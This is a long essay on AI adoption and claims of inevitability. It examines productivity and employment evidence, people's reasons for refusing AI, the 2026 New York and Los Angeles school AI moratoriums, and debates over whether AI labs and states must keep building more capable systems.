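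Employment is harder to interpret because people may lose their jobs to AI whether or not they use it. Last winter the Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 95.7% said it had made no difference, 2.3% said it had increased employment and 2.0% said it had reduced it. Most of the firms surveyed weren't using AI. In 2025 Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Those young people are among the keenest users of AI. If AI caused the fall, it was because employers needed fewer beginners, and using AI more diligently would not have protected all of them.

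A person who abstains now might also suffer later, if early users build up a skill that latecomers can't quickly match. Equitable Growth reports that people who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, which gives this idea some support. But six months is a short time in a career, and skill with one tool may not carry over to the next. At Microsoft, engineers who had used the older assistant were more likely to try the new agent, but had 12% to 15% lower odds of continuing to use it than those who had never used the older one. Sanfilippo's own advice is that people who get nothing from the tools should try again every few months, which assumes that they can still catch up after a late start.

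Social pressure accounts for some of the spread of these tools. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that an engineer's odds of trying the agent were more than three times as high if over a quarter of the people under the same senior manager were using it. Engineers may have shown each other something useful, or they may have followed the crowd. Either could happen without anyone's job being at risk.

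### Why the national figures have hardly moved

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the previous two years. Such ordinary growth seems hard to reconcile with gains of 24% for programmers, or threefold by their own estimate.

Most of the difference comes from how little work involves AI. In the survey that FRED Blog describes, AI assisted with only 6.3% of work hours and saved 2.2% of all work hours. Each assisted hour therefore saved about 21 minutes, which is a large gain on a small share of work. The share of hours saved was 1.6% in late 2024, so even if people turned all the extra time into output, the increase would have added only about 0.6% to productivity in nearly two years. Ordinary fluctuations in the economy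 would easily hide an effect that small. The respondents also estimated their own savings, and METR's first trial showed how unreliable such estimates can be.

The savings work out to about 5.6% of working hours for the 39.2% of workers who had used AI that week, so a typical abstainer lags behind by roughly 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. They can make that up by being slightly better at the job or by skipping a meeting. Heavy users save far more than the average, and they are concentrated in a few occupations.

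### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known argument that this gap will close slowly. By "normal" they mean that AI, which they compare with electricity and the internet, will change the economy over decades, at a speed that people and institutions set.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between AI methods, applications and adoption, which people tend to confuse. Methods are advances in what AI can do, such as a better language model. Applications are products built on those methods, such as a coding agent or a system that drafts medical notes. Adoption is the decision by people and organisations to use the products, which often means changing how they work. A laboratory can improve its methods in months. Building a reliable product takes longer, because a model that succeeds nine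 times in ten may be useless for a job in which the tenth case injures somebody. Adoption is slowest. Factories, for example, kept their line shafts long after they bought electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous and regulators are strict.

Much of the 2026 evidence suggests that AI's effect on work lags behind what it can do. Models improved greatly during the year, but the share of work hours that AI assisted rose slowly. Gallup found that only 14% of employees in organisations that had introduced AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. A common measure of what AI could do predicted that 61% of medical secretaries would use it, but Equitable Growth found that 16.8% did. People also used AI less than predicted to prescribe treatments and check documents for compliance, where privacy rules and the consequences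 of errors limit its use.

Software fits the theory much less well. In about three years, AI coding tools went from a novelty to something nine in ten developers use. Programmers could adopt them quickly because they work on screens, can test the results at once, and need few people's permission. The health figures also fit poorly. Kent Applied reports that between November 2025 and early October 2026, the share of American health care and social assistance businesses using AI rose from 18.1% to 27.6%, while the average rose from 17.3% to 24.6%. This goes against the more specific expectation that regulated fields would trail the average. However, the figures don't show that doctors trust AI with diagnoses, because a clinic that uses it to write appointment reminders counts as a user.

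The data cover too short a period to show whether AI will take decades to diffuse. The share of work hours that AI assists rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in about 21 months. If it keeps rising by 2.2 percentage points every 21 months, AI will assist half of all work hours in about 35 years, as Narayanan and Kapoor might expect. If it keeps growing by the same proportion, it will reach half in a little over eight years. Hours of human work could also become a poor measure if agents do whole jobs with little supervision.

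Slow diffusion would weaken the urgency of the strong claim more than the claim itself. Someone who accepts everything Narayanan and Kapoor say could still believe that firms without AI will be rare by 2045, but would find it hard to justify telling firms that they must adopt AI this quarter to survive.

### Which occupations the claim fits

The claim is now well supported for people who write software for commercial companies. Nearly all of their colleagues use AI, the better studies since late 2025 suggest real gains, some employers dismiss people who refuse to use it, and AI has made possible large rewrites that nobody would attempt by hand. There is still no direct evidence that abstainers earn less or lose work, and Lawson's tenfold gap is far larger than anything researchers have measured across a whole workforce. But a programmer looking for a job at a software company in late 2026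 would be taking a serious risk by refusing to use AI. Hobbyists don't face the same pressure. One of Lawson's readers, a 23-year-old who writes compilers as a hobby, said he hates AI in programming, and he has no competitors who could force him to use it.

It is plausible but unproven that financial analysts, marketers, consultants and others who mostly read and write at work fall behind if they avoid AI tools. Use is common in these jobs, and according to Kemp, 68% of the workers who use AI for writing and editing say it has made them more productive. There is little sign so far that colleagues who don't use it earn less, though the best pay data are two years old. Customer-support staff have larger measured gains from AI but less choice about whether to use it, since their employer usually chooses their software.

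The claim that people who avoid AI fall behind has almost no support for work done by hand or face to face. Equitable Growth found no reported use of AI for driving trucks, collecting specimens from patients or presenting menus to customers. Only 7.6% of receptionists and 10.4% of licensed practical nurses used AI at all, so those who avoid it work the same way as most of their colleagues.

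## Is "AI is here to stay" a reason to use it?

Most people who avoid AI tools have lost little by it so far, but colleagues, managers and head teachers still tell them to start using the tools because AI isn't going away. This advice is partly an argument and partly an attempt to persuade. The argument is weak, but it can still change what people do.

### What persistence is a reason for

When someone says that AI is here to stay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs suggests replacing "AI" with "cancer". Cancer is here to stay too, and nobody concludes that people should welcome it. Jacobs allows that AI may be less bad than many fear, but he objects that people use the phrase to avoid asking whether AI is good. He later found the same phrase in a book promoting online worship. He thought it was even harder to defend there, because any church can stop streaming its services whenever it likes.

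AI itself provides a closer comparison than cancer, which nobody takes up for its advantages. Greenhalgh's *two things that bug me about arguments that generative AI is inevitable* mentions that pupils in American middle and high schools can easily get apps that turn an ordinary photograph of a classmate into a fake nude. Those apps will probably persist as long as any other image software, but no one thinks schools should teach pupils to use them well.

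Persistence is a good reason to understand a technology and prepare for it. Countries train oncologists and pay for screening because cancer is here to stay. A teacher who wishes chatbots had never been invented still needs to know what they can do with an essay question. In *The Myth of Inevitable AI*, Furze quotes the educator Marc Watkins, who calls generative AI "unavoidable, not inevitable". Watkins means that teachers and students have to deal with the technology as it is now, whatever its sellers promise about its future.

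Furze adds that understanding a technology is different from practising with it. He has never met an Australian pupil in the final year of school who couldn't operate a smartphone, and he knows of no school that teaches this. Chatbots are also getting easier to use, so lessons in how to operate them may be a poor use of school time. Some first-hand experience helps, because a person who last tried a chatbot in 2023 will have a badly outdated idea of what one can do. But an afternoon with a current chatbot would fix that without committing anyone to regular use.

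Persistence also affects whether a tool is worth learning. If learning one takes 50 hours and then saves an hour a month, it takes just over four years to recover that time, so the effort makes sense only if the tool will last longer than that. "Here to stay" is a fair answer to someone who fears that the skill will go to waste, though it doesn't show that the tool saves any time. Persistence also makes the decision less urgent, because people can put off learning a tool that will still exist in five years and will probably be cheaper and easier by then. The argument for starting now depends on early users building up a lead that latecomers can't close, and there is little evidence of that so far.

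Greenhalgh, who coordinates a university programme, is most troubled by how people use the argument to dismiss moral objections. Some admit that generative AI has problems but treat its presence as outweighing them. Others tell critics to stop worrying because progress will continue anyway. He calls both responses "moral surrender" because neither group has weighed the harms against any benefit. He accepts that some objections may be mistaken and that the benefits may outweigh others, but he wants someone to make that case.

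His other complaint is that the argument treats people as incapable of changing the world for the better. This is less convincing, because someone can give up on removing AI and still hope to see it regulated. Greenhalgh himself finds the argument "somewhat compelling". Despite his dislike of generative AI, he celebrated when his department hired an AI researcher, and he helped to schedule a course on the subject. This is consistent, because his students will meet AI whatever he thinks of it. That is a reason to teach them about it, and he can still choose not to use it himself.

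### Why people refuse

Gallup asked American employees why they never use AI at work even though their organisation provides it. They could give more than one reason. The most common, given by 46%, was that they prefer to keep working as they do now. Privacy and security worried 43%, and 43% were ethically opposed to AI. Employees who use AI occasionally often gave the first two reasons as well. Those who never use it differed mainly in their ethical objections and their doubts about its usefulness.

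Better technology can remove doubts about usefulness. A lawyer told Fortune (2026) that when she tried AI for legal research, it made things up, even in products built for lawyers. If a product stopped doing that, she would lose her main reason for avoiding it. But an artist who objects because a company trained its model on her drawings would still object if the model drew better, and she may have more reason to, since a better imitation is more likely to take her customers.

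In *Against Vibes Part 2*, the computer scientist William Bowman assumes for the sake of argument that generative models are useful, then asks whether the usual objections still give people reason to avoid them. He rejects the objection that models produce "slop", or low-quality output, because it implies that using them would become ethical once they improved. He finds the same weakness in the objection about electricity, which would no longer apply if the power were clean. He rejects the copyright objection because he thinks copyright itself does harm, and the objection about jobs because he thinks employers, not individual users, decide to lay people off. He accepts only the objection that AI companies are gaining power at other people's expense and using it to do harm.

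Many people who refuse to use AI would disagree with Bowman about copyright or jobs. But they can still apply his method to any objection by working out what would have to change before the objection no longer applied.

| Reason for refusing | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| The output is unreliable | Better models |
| Data centres use too much energy and water | Cleaner power, or models that need far less |
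| Companies trained their models on people's work without asking | Permission and payment |
| Employers will use AI to replace staff | Protection for those staff, since better models add to the threat |
| AI companies are becoming too powerful | Good models that other people own and control |
| Relying on AI weakens the user's own skills | Ways of working that keep the skills in practice |
| The person wants to do the work | Nothing |

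Only the first of these reasons depends entirely on AI working badly. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) gives a rough idea of how often people hold the others. It sorted the ethical reasons that scientists who write code gave for not adopting AI tools. Of 74 mentions, 25 concerned the environment, 24 the conduct of AI companies, and 13 general mistrust of AI systems. Better output would not settle the first two concerns, which made up about two thirds of the mentions. These counts can't show how common moral refusal is, because they leave out everyone who had no ethical objection.

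Many people who don't use AI haven't decided against it. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), an Italian survey, covered 373 people who did not use chatbots. Of these, 222 had decided against chatbots because they preferred not to use them or saw no use for them. The other 151 had never heard of chatbots or didn't know how to use them. Most of this second group wanted help understanding and using chatbots, so they may find it useful to hear that AI is here to stay.

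The argument that AI is here to stay is much less useful to people with a moral objection. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports two studies in which most participants did not oppose AI, but most of those who did said they would still oppose it even if it proved beneficial. The paper concludes that opposition begins with a moral intuition and that people find reasons for it afterwards. That may be true of many opponents, but this answer alone doesn't show it, because someone who refuses on principle to buy stolen bicycles would also say that the quality of the bicycle makes no difference.

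Refusing to use AI on moral grounds is easiest for people who don't depend on the work for money. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) describes interviews with 15 queer artists, most of whom disliked generative AI. Only one made a living mainly from art. The researchers recruited them through Reddit and Twitter and do not claim they are typical. A commercial illustrator with the same convictions could lose commissions by acting on them.

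### Can one person's refusal do any good?

A sceptic can accept the objections to using AI and still argue that refusing is pointless, because it puts the person who refuses at a disadvantage and changes nothing. The disadvantage is real in some occupations, above all commercial programming, and small in most others. The claim that refusal changes nothing is harder to assess.

Bowman partly accepts "AI is here to stay" as a reason to use AI. He argues that investors and lenders keep the industry going, so it would be just as powerful if everyone on Earth boycotted it. That is no longer plausible. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Losing that income would be a disaster for both companies, but a single customer who pays $20 a month accounts for only about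 one part in 400 million of it.

One person's use of AI can have an effect even if it is a tiny share of the total. Suppose 100 million subscribers together cause $5 billion of harm a year, or $50 each on average. A subscriber who gets only $30 of benefit would then do more good than harm by cancelling, even though nobody could detect the difference in the total. One cancellation might prevent much less than $50 of harm, though, because the data centres already exist and the company can sell the spare capacity to someone else.

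One person's refusal might also have an above-average effect if other people follow. In ionathan.ch's *Why I don't use generative AI*, an academic programmer describes how colleagues' enthusiasm creates pressure to join in, since a tool that seems useful to all of them would probably be useful to anyone. The programmer refuses partly to avoid adding to this "mass effect". Microsoft engineers were more likely to try an AI agent when their colleagues used one, which suggests that the effect is real, though it is hard to say how much influence any one person has.

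Some people who refuse to use AI would still refuse if they were sure they had no influence. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who built the early chatbot ELIZA, discussed this in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), which The Convivial Society's *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage* quotes. He had heard a senior university officer defend a decision that many staff and students opposed on moral grounds. The officer said the university could have taken a moral stand, "but what good would that have done?" Weizenbaum replied that the good of a moral act lies in the act itself.

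People who judge actions only by their results will not accept that reply. But they should still be suspicious of the officer's excuse, because he made the decision himself and could have decided differently. An ordinary employee who says "I can't change this" is often right, but someone who runs an institution is much less likely to be.

Bowman has some influence of this kind. He refuses to pay for AI models, apart from about $10 for experiments, but he uses the free access that comes with his job to understand them and teach people about them. He has also worked to restrict their use at his university, with some success. That probably achieves more than his boycott, since a university's rules apply to thousands of people.

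### When whole school districts refuse

Los Angeles schools blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York City's followed in January 2023. The bans didn't last, and by May 2023 New York's schools chancellor was ready to embrace the chatbot (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). Los Angeles launched its own AI platform, Ed, in March 2024, though it later failed (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*). An observer at the time could easily have concluded that schools had no choice about AI.

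In September 2026 both districts restricted it again. The New York terms below come from the city's announcement, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). The Los Angeles terms come from Mills Rodrigo and from Dale (2026), in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*.

| | New York | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| **Pupils covered** | Nearly 600,000, from the age of two to eighth grade | All of the district's roughly 378,000 |
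| **What the district stops** | Pupils' use of software with generative AI | Generative AI on the district's laptops and tablets |
| **How long** | The 2026–27 school year | One year |

New York still lets teachers use AI to plan lessons, and it makes exceptions for some pupils, including those who need AI as a disability aid. Up to 50,000 high-school pupils will try five approved programs under a teacher's supervision. The city will also switch off the AI features of more than 38 programs that schools were previously allowed to use, according to the transcript *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026).

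Mayor Zohran Mamdani treats AI's persistence as a reason to teach older pupils about it, but not as a reason to give it to younger ones. "Just because technology is everywhere doesn't mean that it belongs everywhere," he said, and he accused the technology industry of trying to convince people that AI in early education is inevitable and necessary. But he said that teenagers are growing up in a world full of AI and that it would be irresponsible not to prepare them for it, so every high-school pupil will have two 45-minute lessons a year about AI. He compared AI to a stove, which a six-year-old is too young to use safely but a sixteen-year-old can learn to use.

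Another reason he gave was that he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school pupils, apart from research that AI companies had paid for. A good independent study could remove that objection, and the city plans to review the policy at the end of the year.

Because the restrictions apply to everyone in the same schools, pupils and teachers who want to avoid chatbots lose much less by doing so than they would if others could use them. In March, New York had proposed leaving most decisions about pupils' AI use to individual teachers. Under rules like those, a pupil who writes every essay unaided may get lower marks than a classmate who uses a chatbot, and a teacher who forbids chatbots may worry that other classes will look better.

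Acting school by school had also been difficult. Lincoln Restler, a city council member who supports the new policy, said dozens of parents had complained to him about AI programs that children talked to while learning to read. He said the parents, teachers and principal all opposed the software, but a small group in the education department kept pushing it.

School districts can't control how pupils use AI at home. Ross (2026), in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean*, points out that pupils can still use ChatGPT and similar tools on their own devices. Those whose parents pay for a good chatbot could therefore still have an advantage in homework, and the restrictions might even widen the gap between them and pupils who could only use AI at school. The New York and Los Angeles policies cover only about 2% of American public-school pupils, so teenagers in Los Angeles will compete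 for university places with others whose schools encourage AI.

School districts face less competition than most organisations, because most children go to school near their homes and few families will move because of a chatbot policy. New York and Los Angeles are evidence that large institutions can decline AI when they face little competition, but not that a law firm or a software company could do the same. It is also too early to know how the restrictions have affected learning.

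But they may last longer than the bans of 2023. Coalitions of parents and teachers campaigned for them, and Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition if either district tries to reverse course. The public may also support them. In *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), participants considered a range of possible AI systems and found an AI elementary-school teacher and an AI lawyer the least acceptable to develop.

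### Who gains from talk of inevitability

Mamdani blamed the industry for the idea that schools must use AI, and companies have an obvious motive to promote it. In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (2024), the UMass Boston philosopher Eisikovits finds the same argument in several fields and advises people to notice who is calling AI inevitable and why. But he finds the national-security version compelling, and much of his evidence that businesses gain little from AI is now out of date. A speaker's motive is a reason to check the claim carefully, but it can't show that the claim is false.

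In MIT Technology Review, Langdon Winner argued that the technology prophets of the 1990s earned lecture fees and book contracts by claiming special knowledge of the future. Their listeners got the comfort of believing that the future was already decided and that they only had to find a good place in it. Winner feared that people who ought to be deciding how to use technology in schools and clinics would stop doing so. He quoted a *Forbes* journalist who wrote at length about the loss of privacy, compared it to Orwell's *1984*, and then advised readers to let the chips fall where they may.

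Weizenbaum made a similar point about the people in charge, calling the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience" because it relieves those who believe it of responsibility. "But in fact there are actors," he added. An executive who dismisses staff because "AI is coming for these jobs" has made a decision, though the phrase makes the dismissals sound beyond anyone's control.

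The sociologist Shoshana Zuboff named this way of talking "inevitabilism" in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. In *The sound of inevitability*, the blogger Tom Renner applies the term to language models. A friend who won international debating competitions once told him that the only real trick is to make the other side argue in your terms. Renner thinks technology executives do this when they ask how people will adapt to a future with AI, which skips the question of whether people want that future.

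Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used this kind of framing in the US Senate. According to Leach, Altman contrasted releasing AI gradually, so that society has time to adjust, with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. Most people would prefer the first, but Altman left out the option of not building the system.

Renner's examples vary in strength. One is a remark he attributes to Ginni Rometty, the former head of IBM, that "those who use AI will replace those who don't". Renner reads it as a threat, and he may be right, but it is also a prediction about who will keep their jobs, which researchers can check against pay and employment records. Calling it inevitabilism doesn't refute it, just as calling someone a Luddite doesn't answer their objection to AI.

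The writer L. M. Sacasas goes further in The Convivial Society, arguing that some promoters of AI use their money and power to bring about the spread they predict. He calls this "manufactured inevitability". His main examples are two American universities. Ohio State is requiring its students to learn to use AI, and Purdue has made "AI competency" a condition of graduating. He also mentions the unrequested AI features that companies add to search engines and software updates.

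Sacasas finds it curious that people who are so sure of AI's future feel the need to impose it. One of his readers compared this to John Stuart Mill's argument about women's exclusion from the professions. Mill reasoned that if women really were less able than men, fair competition would keep them out without a rule against them.

The comparison is clever but doesn't quite work for companies. Even a firm that is certain people will use AI has good reason to push its own product over a competitor's. Furze argues that Altman wants OpenAI's product to be everywhere because the company will earn more. The argument works better against universities. If every graduate will obviously need AI, most students will pick it up anyway and a requirement adds little. Purdue could reply that some students would otherwise miss out. That is a fair defence of the requirement, but Purdue would be conceding that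 those students could have graduated without it.

### How a forecast can make itself true

Winner's self-fulfilling prophecy can occur when a technology is worth having only if enough other people have it, as in the earlier model of adoption under pressure.

Suppose that 1,000 firms are considering a new product and differ in how popular they want it to be before they buy. Ten firms will buy it if they expect at least 1% of firms to do so, ten more if they expect at least 2%, and so on up to 100%. If a consultant predicts that 40% of firms will buy the product and everyone believes it, 400 firms will buy and the prediction will come true. A prediction of 70% would also come true, because 700 firms would then buy. If nobody expected any firm to buy, none would. A forecaster whom everyone believes can therefore be right every time in this market without knowing anything about the product.

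Few real markets are like this, since most products have some value of their own. Someone who uses a chatbot to translate a letter gets the translation whether or not the neighbours use one, so forecasts about whether the neighbours will adopt it should make little difference. A company's confidence in its product may not be enough to get it adopted either, as AT&T found with its picturephone.

Purdue's requirement is closer to the example. A certificate in AI skills is valuable mainly if employers expect applicants to have one. If enough universities issue certificates because they think employers will demand them, employers may start to do so because every applicant has one. Graduates would then need the certificate, even if it had never made anyone better at a job.

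### Does the talk change decisions?

Officials who talk about inevitability are easy to find, but showing that such talk changed what they did is much harder. Leach's study of the Senate hearings is probably the best evidence about AI policy. She took passages, mostly about three lines long, from transcripts and recordings and grouped them into themes. They show senators reasoning from inevitability. Senator Blumenthal explained his doubts about a pause by comparing AI to a gold rush in which everybody is trying to reach the gold and hardly anyone is enforcing the law. He knew that experts had called for a pause, and two of them, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, testified at the same hearing.

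Leach believes the senators took up ideas from the industry, but the order of events gives this only limited support. Her closest match is between William Dally of NVIDIA and Senator Cory Booker, who both said that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle. But Booker said it at the first hearing, and Dally didn't testify until the third. Booker may have heard the phrase from other people in the industry, or he may have been using a cliché. The senators also heard arguments against a pause that had nothing to do with inevitability. Dally, for example, told them to weigh concerns about security and misuse against preserving the American lead in AI, which could have led them to oppose a pause even if they thought one was possible.

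Researchers have found similar patterns in companies and governments. Organisation researchers Paul Leonardi and Michele Jackson argued in 2004 that executives in high-tech mergers presented the deals as the unavoidable result of technological change, which helped them close off debate. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites Bareis and Katzenbach's comparison of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, in which all four governments described AI as inevitable. Bareis and Katzenbach think this can lock a government in, because once it has invested because of a promise, it needs the promise to come true.

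Oldenburg and Papyshev claim more broadly that three rival camps all treat AI's path as fixed and so narrow the choices that governments consider. The camps are those who fear that AI will destroy humanity, those who want to speed it up, and critics of its present harms. But Oldenburg and Papyshev analysed only one text from each camp, and two of the three fit the claim badly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects uncontrolled AI to be catastrophic, wants governments to be able to halt it, and would have no reason to ask for that if it thought AI was unstoppable. The Distributed AI Research Institute says that people can refuse harmful systems even when building them is technically possible.

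All of these studies examine what people said or wrote. An experiment could measure the effect directly, for example by giving some managers a forecast that all their competitors will adopt a product, giving others no forecast, and comparing what the two groups buy.

### When it is worth resisting

Allan Dafoe, who argues that competition leaves societies little choice about powerful technologies, thinks critics of inevitability can also do harm. He told 80,000 Hours that people who want to shape history should not have "a naive model of what's possible". In his view, some systems resist change, and every push produces an equal push back. Reformers who don't realise this will waste effort that would achieve more where a change can last. Dafoe works for Google DeepMind, so Eisikovits's advice about motives applies to him too, but his point is sensible.

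Dafoe is right about decisions that rivals can punish. Suppose a trade union persuades one software company to give up coding agents. The company's customers may well move to a competitor, and the union's members will lose their jobs anyway. The union would probably do better to seek redundancy terms or retraining across the whole industry. Telling its members that nothing is inevitable would only encourage them to choose the worse plan.

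Winner and Weizenbaum are right when the speaker is free to decide differently. Purdue could drop its AI requirement next year without losing many students to other universities. Eisikovits recalls that Americans had also come to see smartphones as a fact of life for teenagers, until evidence of harm to teenagers' mental health led school districts to ban phones. Phones persisted, but schools could keep them out of lessons without anyone else's agreement.

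The New York parents sought a pause on AI in the city's schools rather than an end to chatbots everywhere, a target Dafoe might have recommended. Bamberger reports in *NYC parents tell Mayor Mamdani* that they took a petition with more than 2,200 signatures to City Hall, because the mayor controls the schools and could order a pause himself. They asked for a two-year pause and got one year, with no ban for high schools. But in March the city had been planning to let individual teachers decide, and it dropped that plan after parents objected. If the parents had accepted that AI in the classroom was inevitable, their younger children would probably be using it now.

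## Must every laboratory and state keep building more capable AI?

School districts can do without chatbots for a year partly because they have few competitors. AI companies have several close competitors, and many of their employees think this makes it hard for any one company to slow down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

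The everyday version of the inevitability argument is "if we don't build it, someone else will". This may mean that more capable AI will exist whatever one company does, which is a claim about invention. Or it may mean that a company that stops will lose its place among the leaders, which is a claim of strong inevitability. Someone can accept the claim about invention and still stop building, just as a shopkeeper can know that smokers will buy cigarettes elsewhere and still refuse to sell them.

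If one company stopped building more capable AI, how soon another built it would depend on how far apart the companies were. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right, closing the leading company would delay the most capable AI by a few months, and closing all the American ones would delay it by up to about a year. The real delays might be longer, because followers learn from the leaders' products and research.

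A company that says others would keep building more capable AI if it stopped is mostly right. But suppose five companies each continue only because the other four would. Each is right that the others would continue, but all five would stop if they could trust one another to do the same.

### A future that is "already written"

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the fullest case that if one developer doesn't build more capable AI, another will. They founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate whole jobs. They call the choice between building tools that assist workers and agents that replace them a false one, arguing that someone will build the agents anyway.

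Barnett and colleagues argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the broad course of civilisation. Each invention depends on earlier ones, and they say people discover this "tech tree" rather than design it. In 1886, for example, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminium. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, but both had irrigated farms, cities laid out in grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues also estimate that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

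The GPT-4 example is the most relevant to AI. It suggests that companies seize an opportunity quickly, though hardly anyone was trying to hold them back at the time. The Aztec example shows that societies with "roughly the same technologies" can still differ in important ones. The Spanish had steel weapons, guns and ocean-going ships, and the Aztecs did not. Even if the Aztecs would have invented these things eventually, they lost their empire because they did not have them when the Spanish arrived.

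Barnett and colleagues expect readers to object that people have restrained nuclear power and human cloning. They reply that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas can replace it, and that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They think a fairer test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons. That is a good test, but the history of nuclear weapons only partly supports their argument. Several countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread, but most countries that considered building them gave up.

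Their other examples involve technologies that already existed. Catholic monarchs failed to control the printing press, Britain failed to stop its machine designs from spreading abroad, and the United States gave up trying to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. These examples are good evidence that governments struggle to contain a technology once people have it, but they do not show that governments cannot delay its invention.

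Before the essay's section headed "Full automation is inevitable", Barnett and colleagues mostly argue that people will develop certain technologies. In that section they turn to adoption, predicting that a country that turns AI down will soon lag well behind the others. To explain why they think full automation will win, they compare a person with a vacuum cleaner, who has to be in each room, with a thousand robots, which can clean a thousand rooms without anyone there.

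This explains why a hotel might prefer robots once they were cheap and reliable, but not how far or how soon a country without them would fall behind. A country could also use AI heavily without automating everything, for example by requiring a human doctor to approve every prescription. Barnett and colleagues concede that delaying a technology or regulating its use may be possible, and most of what governments propose to do about AI falls into those two categories.

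Inevitability also doesn't show that anyone should hurry. Even if full automation is certain to come, a worker who is 40 today has good reason to care whether it comes in 2035 or 2065. Barnett and colleagues base their case for speeding it up on a separate argument, that automation would bring medical cures and great wealth.

### Replies to the Mechanize founders

The AI safety writer Ilija Lichkovski replied that history depends heavily on a few people and events, and that technology can take diverging paths. He describes this influence as a power law, in which a small number of cases account for most of the total effect. His main example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack, which may have prevented a nuclear war. *Human agency at stake*,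 by a colleague, discusses Lichkovski's reply.

Petrov's decision is strong evidence that individual choices matter, but weaker evidence against the claim that technologies arrive on schedule, because the missiles already existed when he had to decide.

Lichkovski also argues that institutions determine what a society does with a technology. American engineers know how high-speed trains work, but California has spent years and billions of dollars on a line that still isn't running. The United States has remained rich without such trains, so this is a fair example against strong inevitability. His example of printing is less clear, because it involves a practical constraint of the kind that Barnett and colleagues think shapes history. China had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it changed China less than it changed Europe because Chinese printers needed thousands of characters.

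He argues more broadly that small differences add up and make histories diverge. That sometimes happens, but small differences can also disappear, as when two streams that start a metre apart end up in the same river. Neither side shows which pattern fits technology better. Both could be partly right if, as Clancy expects, a rerun of history would produce the major technologies again, but at different times and in different forms.

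The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that Barnett and colleagues treat humanity's poor coordination as permanent, when it could improve. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, borrows an image from the military historian Alex Roland, in which people choose twice, once when they open a door by inventing something and again when they walk through it. Roland adds that people who want to go through may pay others to open the door. That is a fair description of AI, since investors and customers pay the laboratories to build it. Investors and customers, as well as laboratories, could therefore slow AI down.

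### What the heads of the laboratories believe

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compares two essays from autumn 2024, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. He concludes that both present artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most of what people can) as historically inevitable and the companies building it as indispensable.

This fits Altman's essay better than Amodei's. Altman lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, then describes a path from there to the Intelligence Age. Barkett points out that a path leads to a place that already exists. Even so, Altman writes that this path is paved with "compute, energy, and human will", so he does not think the Intelligence Age will arrive without anyone trying. Amodei's nearest equivalent is about democracy and the rule of law, and he expressly avoids calling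 even those inevitable. He writes that humanity was already heading toward them, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency".

Amodei's later essays are better evidence of what he thinks. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he calls humanity's passage to powerful AI "turbulent and inevitable", but says the belief in inevitable doom is false and self-fulfilling. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but insists that the size of the risks depends on the choices of developers and governments. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, so he evidently thinks his own company could stop even though the world can't.

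Amodei wants to stay in the race so that he can influence other companies. When people take a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies usually become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and thinks it works best for the company in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a leader also spurs its rivals to build more capable AI. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. He also accepts that a company further back can still influence others, so by his own account a company that slowed down would lose some of its influence but not all of it.

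### Can one company slow down alone?

In June 2026, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Three months later, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as winning the AI race. A leading company can therefore survive a short interruption to its sales, at least when its main rival faces restrictions too.

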